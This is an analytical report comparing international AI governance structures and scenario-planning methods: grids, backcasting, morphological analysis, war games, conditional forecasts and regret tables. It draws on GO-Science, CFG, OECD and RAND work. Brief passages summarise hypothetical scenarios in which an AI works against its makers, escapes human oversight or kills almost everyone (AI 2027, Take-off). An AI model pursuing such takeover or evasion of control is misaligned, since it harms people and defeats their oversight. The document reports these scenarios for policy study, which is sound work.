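A central body has more power and can keep policies consistent. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching the rules of the WTO, the central body for trade. Environmental policy has no central body, and for years the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to use HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. Having many bodies also means many meetings, which poorer governments and charities can't always afford to attend.

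However, central bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Central bodies are also brittle, because one failure affects everything they do and lobbyists have only one institution to win over. The WTO, which Cihon and colleagues hold up as a success, has since proved brittle. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019, when the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

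A central body usually also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States has still left twice.

When there are many international bodies, governments can take an issue to whichever one suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. But campaigners used the same tactic to get a ban on landmines when talks in the usual forum had stalled. WAICO, which China founded, gives governments another place to take questions about AI.

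Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps, and suggest using software to compare the bodies' documents. Turobov's project comes close, but it counted the themes that bodies share, which is a poor way to find contradictions or gaps.

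### Which risks need common rules

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues against waiting for global rules. It argues that the important decisions about AI will be made where people use it, such as in banks, hospitals and city governments, and that the companies that learn to work with incompatible rules will shape AI's future.

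This is good advice to a company, and reasonable for harms that stay local. If Brazil has weak rules on credit scoring, the harm falls mostly on Brazilians. The advice is much less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm can cross borders. Suppose 20 countries can each build such a model, and each country's rules independently have a 99% chance of preventing its release. The chance that at least one country fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one country's rules are only 80% effective, the chance rises to about 34%, and the other 19 can do little about it with their own laws.

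*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that current international efforts don't appear on track to detect or prevent the development of unacceptably dangerous systems. It proposes a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general commitments and leaves the details to later protocols. Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 study, has since explored the same kind of treaty in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024).

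Governments protected the ozone layer with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting specific chemicals two years later. This design eases the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, because a country can join the convention before it accepts every protocol. But the United States and China would have to accept the strict protocol on dangerous AI models, because they are the countries most able to build them.

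## How scenarios of AI's future are built

Nobody knows whether the United States and China would accept a binding protocol on dangerous models. Governments still have to write laws and buy computers, so many use scenarios to prepare for several outcomes. A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, meant for testing plans and not as a prediction.

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) recount in *Polyscene* how Shell's planners wrote a range of stories, including one in which producing countries restricted the oil supply and one in which growth continued. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption. Analysts usually want a scenario to be possible, internally consistent, relevant to a real decision and challenging to the organisation's expectations. They also want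 the scenarios in a set to differ in structure, not just in severity.

### Crossing two uncertainties

In the simplest method, planners list the factors that might shape the future and pick two critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course nobody knows. They draw these two as the axes of a grid, with opposite outcomes at the ends of each axis, and write a story for each of the four corners.

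The OECD (2024) prepared four scenarios for a meeting of its Global Strategy Group that October, where officials, business representatives and trade unionists discussed how the world might govern AI. The OECD based them loosely on a grid of two possible priorities for the global governance system.

| | Inclusion and access: high priority | Inclusion and access: low priority |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety and responsibility: high priority** | Ideal case: trustworthy AI that benefits everyone | AI is fairly safe, but many people go without it |
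| **Safety and responsibility: low priority** | AI reaches many people but is less safe | Worst case: AI is neither safe nor widely available |

The grid is easy to remember, which suits a day-and-a-half discussion. But both axes are goals, so everyone knows from the start which corner is best. The grid also can't distinguish convergence from fragmentation. If Washington and Beijing each ran a safe AI system and supplied it generously to their partners, that world would fall in the same corner as one with a single treaty and a single market.

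Planners who care whether AI converges or fragments have to make that an axis of their scenarios. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank CEPS, uses a grid with one axis running from coordinated to fragmented global governance and the other from market-driven to government-driven research. Twenty-one experts met for two days to imagine headlines from 2045. Members of another group then marked which parts of each story followed from its corner of the grid and which didn't.

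The experts thought coordinated governance had more potential for good than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to make standards hard to enforce across borders, but also to give countries more autonomy and room to innovate at home. The two axes leave much of a scenario undetermined, since the experts wrote two quite different stories that both combined coordinated governance with market-driven research. In the first, states were weak and competed for companies' attention. After criticism from the other group, the experts added a second in which coordination strengthened governments, which then enforced the rules.

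The choice of axes also limits what readers can learn from a set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the OECD in February, presents four more scenarios, which vary the pace of AI progress. They help a government consider how capable AI might become, but they aren't designed to compare a connected world with a divided one.

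### Working back from a chosen future

Planners using a grid work forward from today's uncertainties. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes backcasting, in which planners instead agree on a future they want and work back to the present, identifying the actions needed to reach it. They also separate what they control from what they can only influence, and look for measures that would help in several futures.

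Suppose British officials want American and Chinese AI agents to be able to do business with each other by 2035. By 2033, each country would have to accept the other's proof of an agent's identity. That would require an agreement by about 2031 on who issues and revokes such proofs. Before signing, both governments would probably want a 2029 trial in something harmless, such as hotel bookings. For the trial, engineers would need to design a gateway between the American and Chinese protocols in 2027. Britain could pay for the gateway and host the trial, but it could only try to persuade Washington and Beijing to sign.

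A plan like this shows what a route requires but not how likely anyone is to complete it. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

RAND, an American research organisation, calls backcasting "explicitly normative" because it starts from what people hope for (RAND, 2025). At a workshop in Washington in June 2024, RAND and its partners combined it with historical examples. They worried that AI could change society so much that participants would struggle to imagine the result.

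CEPS tried backcasting from futures that nobody had chosen as goals. The Aires Gomes team had a second grid, which covered how fast AI improves and whether it replaces workers or assists them. Pairing its four corners with those of the first grid gives 16 futures, and the team picked two that seemed coherent and different. One was coordinated, market-driven and fast, and the other was fragmented, government-led and slow. The experts had to find good European policies within each future, accepting conditions such as protectionist trade blocs that had left Europe short of resources. The team admits that this was conceptually difficult. Because the only fragmented future was also the slow one, the exercise couldn't show which problems came from fragmentation and which from slow progress.

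The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways is a less clear case. *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI* (elteerkers, 2025) describes two futures that Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers developed through expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. In one, people get many of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful tools with little ability to act on their own. In the other, called "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology from the bottom up and prioritise defensive technologies. *Two new AI futures mapped out* gives 2035 as the date for both.

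AI Pathways partly resembles backcasting. In its announcement, the Institute asks what it would take to reach each future, and the reports include timelines and enabling conditions. Both futures are also attractive. According to a reader who quotes the Tool AI report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred that future, at least for the near term. But the Institute says it isn't prescribing a single preferred outcome, and it doesn't describe starting in 2035 and working back. AI Pathways is probably best described as two hopeful scenarios with an account of the conditions they need. The Institute also arranged for people to forecast milestones from both futures on Metaculus, a forecasting website, which partly supplies the probabilities that a backcast lacks.

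### Combining many uncertainties

Scenarios built on two axes leave out most of the uncertainties that might matter. If every uncertainty has two outcomes, each added uncertainty doubles the number of combinations, so two uncertainties give 4 combinations, five give 32, and nine give 512. Morphological analysis lets planners search these combinations without writing a story for each. They compare the outcomes in pairs and strike out every combination that contains a pair they consider inconsistent. Striking out one pair removes a quarter of the original combinations, however many uncertainties there are.

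GO-Science used this method in 2023, in time for the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) lists the five uncertainties:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and has access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
- how far countries cooperate

The team gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against the others reduced these to 13. Four incompatible pairs of outcomes can be enough to eliminate the other 19. Experts then voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and informative.

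The team rejected combinations that failed the consistency test because it judged them incoherent or implausible, whereas those that lost the vote were only less useful and might have been just as likely as the ones chosen. GO-Science also left out largely benign futures because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. Perhaps partly for that reason, none of the five scenarios scored more than 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. A reader who mistook them for the full range of possible futures might conclude that close cooperation was out of reach.

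### The British scenarios of June 2026

GO-Science published a new set of scenarios on 15 June 2026. It kept most of the uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, since people can use AI widely without it replacing many workers. The new set has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. A 1 is the lowest outcome that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030 and a 5 is the highest, so even a 1 for capability means much better AI than today's.

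Two of the axes are relevant to convergence.

- **Distribution and model access.** At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI, and their closed models far outperform open ones. At 5, many companies and countries compete, open and closed models are similarly capable, and everyone can afford the best systems.
- **Global cooperation.** At 1, rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict and disrupts supply chains. At 5, countries still compete and put AI to military use, but they agree on shared standards for governing it, and supply chains are fairly stable.

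| Scenario | Distribution | Cooperation | Who supplies the leading AI in 2030 | Relations between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 3 | The US, by a narrow margin, with low prices and strong open models | More trade controls, but good cyber defences prevent serious escalation |
| Open Frontier | 5 | 2 | American, European and Chinese companies | Two spheres of influence and conflict in East Asia |
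| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Several American companies | Allies share safety standards, and compliance elsewhere is partial |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 1 | Two American companies | Access to the best AI depends partly on political alignment |
| Take-Off | 2 | 1 | A partnership of the US government and leading companies, with China close behind | Rival alliances and an arms race |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but its full description has a 3.)

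In the Open Frontier scenario, wide access coexists with weak cooperation. Conflict disrupts supply chains and chips become scarce. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which cost less and need less computing power. The most valuable American companies lose ground, and by 2030 most countries have several suppliers. The United States and China lead separate blocs, and Western rules have little influence over Chinese models. This scenario is consistent with García-Herrero's forecast that hardware will divide while models spread.

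Wide access doesn't spread control evenly either. In Open Frontier, Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe, and China sets the standards in practice across most regions. A country in those regions could download a model for free and still depend on China for updates and security.

Transformation Economy has the opposite combination. Most users everywhere rely on the models of two American companies, so AI has converged in the sense that it is under common control, although governments barely cooperate and other countries have little say. The scenario's two scores of 1 therefore do not mean that AI has split into many incompatible systems.

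The cooperation axis is harder to interpret because it combines shared standards, the absence of conflict and stable supply chains, which may not occur together. The United States and China, for example, could agree on safety tests while refusing to sell each other chips. A scenario can also get the top score without full global cooperation. Augmented Growth gets a 5 because the EU, the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and other allies agree on standards for the most capable models. Other countries follow those standards only in part, and suspicion of cheating is growing.

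GO-Science also describes how the uncertainties influence one another, and many of these influences could have opposite effects. It expects more capable AI to encourage an arms race and so reduce cooperation, but says that such AI could also bring countries together. Weak cooperation leads to poor security, but poor security might frighten governments into cooperating, as dangerous incidents do in Augmented Growth. Because these effects are so uncertain, planners can confidently rule out very few combinations.

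The scenarios leave out new British government policies so that officials can add one and see how it performs. This comes close to testing whether a choice decides an outcome, but the officials have to judge for themselves what the policy would do. The scenarios already include American and Chinese decisions, which probably matter more.

Departments can adapt the set of scenarios to their own work. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable, and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That choice is reasonable for studying how hospitals will cope with powerful AI, but it excluded Open Frontier, the only scenario with a distribution score above 3 and the one in which a health service would have the widest choice of suppliers.

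### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis on a larger scale. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that it thought would matter to policymakers and were fairly independent of one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how well AI can work unaided. It then turned the nine factors into yes-or-no questions, which give 512 possible combinations of answers. One question was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, had a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models.

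The team describes four rules for removing combinations:

- The United States and China don't enter an all-out AI race unless AI can greatly speed up AI research.
- Unless there is a multilateral agreement, no developer is a year ahead of everyone else while America's lead over China is less than a year.
- If AI can't greatly speed up AI research, a failure to align very advanced AI with its developers' goals is less of a concern, so combinations with both can go.
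- Powerful open-weight models always come with large-scale misuse.

If the team used only these rules, 210 combinations remained. The team then grouped futures that seemed similar into about ten storylines because it thought their differences didn't matter much for policy.

The second rule rests on an assumption, presumably that the leading developer would be American. That was a sensible guess in 2025, but the two conditions can both hold without it. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, America's lead over China would be less than a year.

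The last rule has more effect on how the scenarios portray convergence. The team says it left out scenarios with powerful open models but no serious misuse because misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because a harmless outcome was unlikely. A reader who doesn't know this could easily conclude that sharing powerful models always ends badly.

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios with two endings each, and chart them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is.

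- In Plateau, progress slows and open models help other developers catch up.
- In Big AI, a handful of American companies dominate because they control chips, cloud computing and distribution.
- In Diplomacy, fears about safety lead countries to cooperate, though AI World notes that innovation slows and enforcement is fragile.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China treat AI as vital to national security. The team first assumed this would end in open conflict, then added a second ending with a lasting but calmer division, after experts objected.
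- In Take-off, AI improves itself so quickly that people may lose the ability to oversee it.

The concentration axis is roughly the reverse of GO-Science's distribution axis. But the chart has no axis for cooperation, which is the main difference between Diplomacy and Arms Race.

Open Frontier and Decentralised Mayhem, one of the endings to Plateau, both have capable open models, cyberattacks and poor relations between the great powers. In Open Frontier, the rules don't converge. In Decentralised Mayhem, the attacks alarm the United States, the EU and China into passing similar laws against publishing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even though the three often ignore attacks on one another. China proposed the same threshold for export licences in October 2026. Neither story is obviously wrong, so we can't predict from wide access to models alone whether rules will converge.

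The two sets agree more closely about what leads countries to cooperate. In Augmented Growth and Diplomacy, countries cooperate after a serious AI incident, as they do in one of the AI triad scenarios. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people, including Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, advised both GO-Science and the Centre. Experts may also find a disaster the easiest way to explain why rivals would change course.

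### Sixteen futures for the AI stack

A small example shows how much depends on the consistency judgements. If by 2035 the United States and China either share or have split each of four layers of the AI stack (chips, models, protocols and rules), there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations.

Suppose a planner thinks that countries with the same models would also connect them in the same way, and so rules out combinations with shared models and split protocols. That removes four of the 16 combinations. The planner then reasons that countries friendly enough to trade chips would also use each other's models, and rules out combinations with shared chips and split models. That removes another four and leaves eight.

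| Chips | Models | Combinations at first | After the first rule | After both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared | Split | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Split | Shared | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Split | Split | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **16** | **12** | **8** |

In all the futures that remain, if the two countries share chips, they also share models and protocols. This pattern comes entirely from the rules and would appear whatever the world was like, so it gives the planner no grounds to advise a government that keeping the chip trade open will keep models and protocols shared.

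The second rule is also false. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips for years while ChatGPT and other American chatbots were officially unavailable in China. The combination the planner ruled out had already happened, so the planner has to restore the four futures, which brings the count back to 12.

The planner could reply that this was only partial sharing, since the chips were often weaker versions made for China and Chinese developers could download American open-weight models. That is fair, but it means two outcomes per layer are too few. Adding a "partly shared" outcome to each layer would give 81 combinations and many more pairs to judge.

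The first rule is also doubtful, since the same open-weight model could use MCP in Singapore and China's own standard in Shanghai. If this possibility invalidates the rule, the analysis eliminates none of the 16 combinations.

Even a correct list of combinations would omit the order of events because, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, morphological analysis produces only end states. A future in which both chips and models have split counts as one combination, whichever split first. But if models split last, hospitals around the world may already have downloaded the other side's model weights and can keep using them.

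Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote Polyscene, software that builds scenarios from chains of events instead. They gave it the relations among six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. The software reached eight outcomes, which included each of the three wars that broke out among these countries by the start of 2026. The researchers wrote the rules after the wars had begun, which makes this result less impressive. Someone still has to decide which events can follow which, just as the planner has to decide which outcomes go together.

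Ruling out a possible combination is a worse mistake than keeping an impossible one, because it may leave a government with no plan if that combination occurs, while keeping an impossible one only wastes a little of the planner's time. Shared chips with split models could easily return, for instance if the US kept approving sales of Nvidia's H200 while China restricted exports of its best models and kept American ones out. It therefore makes sense to look for a past counterexample before ruling out any combination, and to keep the combination if nobody can explain what would prevent it.

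## What comparing scenarios can and cannot show

The people who write a scenario decide what each event in it leads to. If they believe that a treaty would keep the chip trade open, a treaty in their story will keep it open. Officials may learn a lot from reading the story, but it isn't evidence that treaties have this effect. Likewise, a scenario can't prove that governance and infrastructure choices decide whether AI converges or fragments if its writers assumed this from the start.

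Officials can use the British scenarios to judge how a policy would fare in each future. But GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely the futures are, so the exercise can't show whether the policy would make one of them more likely. The exercise may still be enough for Britain, which probably can't settle relations between the United States and China, but it is much less useful to the American and Chinese governments, whose decisions may help determine which future occurs.

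To learn what a choice changes, someone has to compare events with it and without it.

### One story with two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues came close to this in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It tells a single story up to late 2027, when a committee of executives and officials learns that an American company's best AI may be working against its makers. In one ending, the committee lets the work continue, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows the work, researchers build a safer system, and people survive.

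Two endings to one story isolate the effect of a decision better than a grid does, because the corners of a grid differ in many ways. But the writers still chose what that effect would be. The slowdown succeeds because they assumed researchers could fix the AI in the extra time. If the technical problem were harder, both endings might be equally bad. The decision also affects convergence less than survival, since American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a deal between the two countries in both endings.

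Software could make such comparisons stricter. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that an analyst can rerun their program, Polyscene, whenever conditions change. An analyst could also delete one event from its list, such as a chip embargo, and see which endings disappear. This would prevent analysts from improving one ending as they write it, but the result would still depend on the rules about which events can lead to which.

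### Games with human players

Players in a game can surprise its designer, unlike characters in a story. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulated crises for officials, executives and researchers. The crises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each session lasts two hours, so attendance averaged about 13 players.

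*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of these scenarios, "Two Moonshots". Players' advice to the US government depended on how long they thought the government had to respond to an AGI, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. If real officials think the same way, their beliefs about AI may affect the rivalry as much as its actual capabilities do.

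Such games are useful rehearsals but weak tests of a policy. If one group plays with a treaty and another without, any difference in the results may come from the players rather than the treaty. A fair test would randomly assign many groups to play with or without the treaty, but 52 sessions spread over nine scenarios average fewer than six each.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a simpler game with many more repetitions. They paired up 338 people, who chose each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more right away. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, which applied only if that player won or tied. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version,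 and someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected the maximum risk to affect how often people chose Unsafe, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

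The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to their rivals. If a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often, but only one of the two fullest statistical models found a significant effect of race position after both players had chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way.

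The paper recommends reducing competitive pressure on AI developers, but the experiment can't show what less competition would do, because every pair competed under the same rules and only the risk varied. A follow-up could test a treaty on a small scale by letting half of the pairs sign a binding promise to play Safe.

Using language models instead of people would make it easy to run thousands of such games, but a policy that works on the models might not work on people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that models tend towards extreme strategies in these races and differ from one another in how they respond to risk and to opponents. Models that could recite the rules sometimes failed to track the state of the game, and presenting the same situation differently could change their later moves.

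### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, recommend asking forecasters conditional questions. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. A conditional forecast gives one probability if the government adopts the policy and another if it doesn't. Anyone who says choices decide whether there is a split in chips (F) needs to estimate these two probabilities, P(F | a) and P(F | b).

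The best-known conditional forecasts about AI depend on events rather than policies. In 2024, for instance, the Forecasting Research Institute published "conditional trees", for which it asked forecasters how much various events would change their estimates of the risk of a later AI catastrophe.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments don't adopt policies at random. Suppose relations between the United States and China in 2030 are equally likely to be good or bad. If they are bad, Washington has an 80% chance of tightening chip controls, and chips have a 70% chance of splitting. If they are good, the chances are 20% and 30%. Suppose also that tighter controls have no effect on whether chips split. A forecaster who knows all this will still put the chance of a split at 62% if Washington tightens controls and 38% if it doesn't, because tighter controls are a sign of bad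 relations.

One remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that a coin toss settles the decision, so that the choice reveals nothing about relations. Checking the forecasts is harder, because Washington will either tighten controls or not, and nobody will find out whether the forecast for the option it rejects was right.

### Early indicators

Governments can also watch for signs of which future is arriving. A sign is most useful when it is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose a government thinks a full split has a 30% chance and a split in hardware alone has a 70% chance. A further fall in Nvidia's sales in China should change these estimates very little, because it is about equally likely in both futures. But suppose China refuses an export licence for a new open-weight model, and that the chance of this was 60% if a full split is coming and 10% otherwise. The probability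 of a full split then rises from 30% to 72%, since 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and 0.18 is 72% of their total, 0.25.

Sarma and colleagues propose five things to watch:

- how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems
- how much AI research it automates
- what it adds to productivity
- how much companies spend on computing
- how well it performs tasks that bear on national security

These indicators were chosen to track how capable AI becomes, so a government that cares about fragmentation would have to add its own.

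The review also recommends reassessing plans after certain events, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own. But it warns against letting indicators trigger a response automatically, because AI has already passed many impressive thresholds, such as professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy. Thresholds can quickly become out of date. By June 2026, GO-Science was already citing early signs that AI could do coding tasks that take people weeks.

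### A regret table

A government that can't estimate the probabilities of different futures can still compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's score in a given future and the best score available in that future. For example, a country that buys most of its AI from abroad might face three possible futures. In the first, the American and Chinese systems work together; in the second, every layer splits; in the third, only hardware splits, as García-Herrero expects. The table gives each plan an invented score in each future, with the regret in brackets.

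| Plan | Convergence | Full split | Hardware-only split | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on one bloc | 8 (1) | 7 (0) | 6 (2) | 2 |
| Buy from both | 9 (0) | 2 (5) | 8 (0) | 5 |
| Build at home | 4 (5) | 5 (2) | 5 (3) | 5 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Here that plan is relying on one bloc. Building at home is a worse choice than relying on one bloc under any sensible rule, because it scores lower in all three futures.

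The choice between the other two plans depends on the score of 2 given to buying from both in a full split. The country could perhaps raise that score by stockpiling chips and downloading model weights in advance, so that losing one supplier did less harm. Any score above 5 would make buying from both the better plan. A score of 6, for example, would reduce its largest regret to 1.

A known weakness of minimax regret is that adding a losing plan can change which of the other plans wins. Suppose the country could also rely entirely on trading between the two chip systems, which would score 12 in a hardware-only split and 1 otherwise. This plan's largest regret is 8, so nobody following the rule would choose it. Once it is included, however, relying on one bloc has a regret of 6 in a hardware-only split. The largest regret from buying from both is still 5, so buying from both now wins even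 though the scores of both plans are the same as before.

The rule also ignores how likely each scenario is, even when the government has some idea. Suppose convergence and a hardware-only split are equally likely, and a full split has probability f. Relying on one bloc then scores 7 on average, whatever f is. With the original scores, buying from both averages 8.5 − 6.5f, which is more than 7 when f is below about 23%. A government that is confident a full split is unlikely should probably buy from both, whatever the largest regret from that choice.

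The comparison so far assumes that the country's plan has no effect on which future arrives. That is reasonable for one small country but not for fifty. Suppose a full split has a 40% chance if all fifty rely on one bloc, and a 10% chance if they all buy from both. Each country then averages 7 in the first case and 7.85 in the second. But a country that buys from both while the others rely on one bloc averages only 5.9. The countries would do better if they all bought from both, but whichever went first would do worse until others followed. A regret table for a single country does not show this.

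### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method from the 2000s, applies the same thinking to many more futures. Analysts test a plan in each one, find the conditions in which it fails, change the plan and test it again. For example, they might add a stockpile to the plan of buying from both suppliers. They aim for a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them.

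*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies these principles to AI emergencies and argues that ranking risks by likelihood can leave a government ready for the wrong one. Pandemic influenza, for example, topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain had not prepared for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

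They considered four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they sampled scenarios from every combination of three yes-or-no factors, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then asked whether a government ability, such as containing a deployed model, would help in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it.

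Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every decision rule the researchers tried. If that result holds, governments could start on both before they agree about how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. These results are very preliminary, as the researchers acknowledge. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, and at most two people rated each one.

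The choice of scenarios can also make a policy look robust. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 American emergency-planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the government thought it needed. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop of about 30 people that the Canadian government co-hosted in March 2025. International cooperation is the main response to three of its five scenarios. But all three involve superintelligent AI, and the organisers had picked scenarios that would illustrate neglected security risks. If three scenarios had been about slow progress instead, promoting the use of AI might have looked robust.

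### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Planners often say that scenarios help people think better. Paul Schoemaker tested this in experiments published in 1993 and found that people gave wider ranges for quantities they were unsure about after working through scenarios. This is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow, but a wide range is not necessarily accurate. In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made people less influenced by how a choice was worded.

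Shardul Phadnis and colleagues got a more mixed result in 2015 from three field experiments with experts judging long-range investments. The experts came to like an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had used, and less if it did badly, but their confidence didn't change on average. After using a scenario, they also tended to prefer flexible investments. So scenarios may encourage useful caution, but whoever writes them can also sway the decision.

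Philip Tetlock described a more serious problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After he asked experts to work through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan, their probabilities for outcomes that couldn't all happen added up to much more than 100%. "Foxes", his term for experts who drew on many ideas, were more prone to this than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea.

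Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine but can't make it more likely. A crisis over Taiwan followed by a Chinese ban on exporting model weights can't be more likely than a Chinese ban for any reason. Suppose an official gives a full split a 30% chance, then reads vivid accounts of three mutually exclusive ways it could happen and gives each one 20%. The official's estimate of a split has doubled to 60% without any new facts.

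Schoemaker's and Tetlock's findings are compatible. Scenarios make neglected outcomes easier to imagine, which helps people who are too sure of one future but worsens estimates that were already about right. Officials can guard against this by checking that the probabilities they assign still add up to 100%.

Few of the claims made for scenario planning rest on tests like these. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely provides robust evidence. An earlier European Environment Agency review of 52 scenario evaluation studies also reported a shortage of research on scenarios' influence. The field lacks experiments but does have reviews. The bibliography of *Scenario Planning in Organization* includes one from 2001 and a 2023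 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette on types of scenario planning and their effectiveness.

### How past scenarios have fared

GO-Science's first AI scenarios, published in 2023, describe 2030, so nobody can fully judge their accuracy yet. In an annex to the 2026 set, GO-Science lists what it changed in each scenario but does not assess how well the scenarios matched events. The changes still give some idea of which parts lasted.

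| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI no longer conclusively disappoints, and adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with more on the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
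| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place in the set |

The AI Disappoints scenario has held up worst. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. GO-Science cites its finding that these tasks grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling in length roughly every three months. GO-Science now considers it unlikely that AI will conclusively disappoint.

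The list of uncertainties has lasted better, since GO-Science kept nearly all of it. This suggests the team was better at identifying what mattered in 2023 than at judging how far each factor could go. But GO-Science was assessing its own work, and the categories are so broad that few events could have fallen outside them.

Relations between the powers have worsened since 2023, yet adding Augmented Growth raised the highest cooperation score in the set from 3 to 5. This may be reasonable, because scenarios should cover what could happen as well as what is happening. But readers can't treat the change in scores as a forecast about fragmentation.

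The Internet Society's scenarios from 2009 are old enough to judge, and they deal directly with whether a technology stays connected. There were four:

- In Common Pool, the internet stays open and decentralised, and anyone can build on it.
- In Boutique Networks, governments, regions and large companies run networks of their own and lose much of the benefit of a shared one.
- In Moats and Drawbridges, a few powerful companies and strict regulation control the internet, and innovation suffers.
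- In Porous Garden, the network remains global, but people reach content and services through particular companies' devices and app stores.

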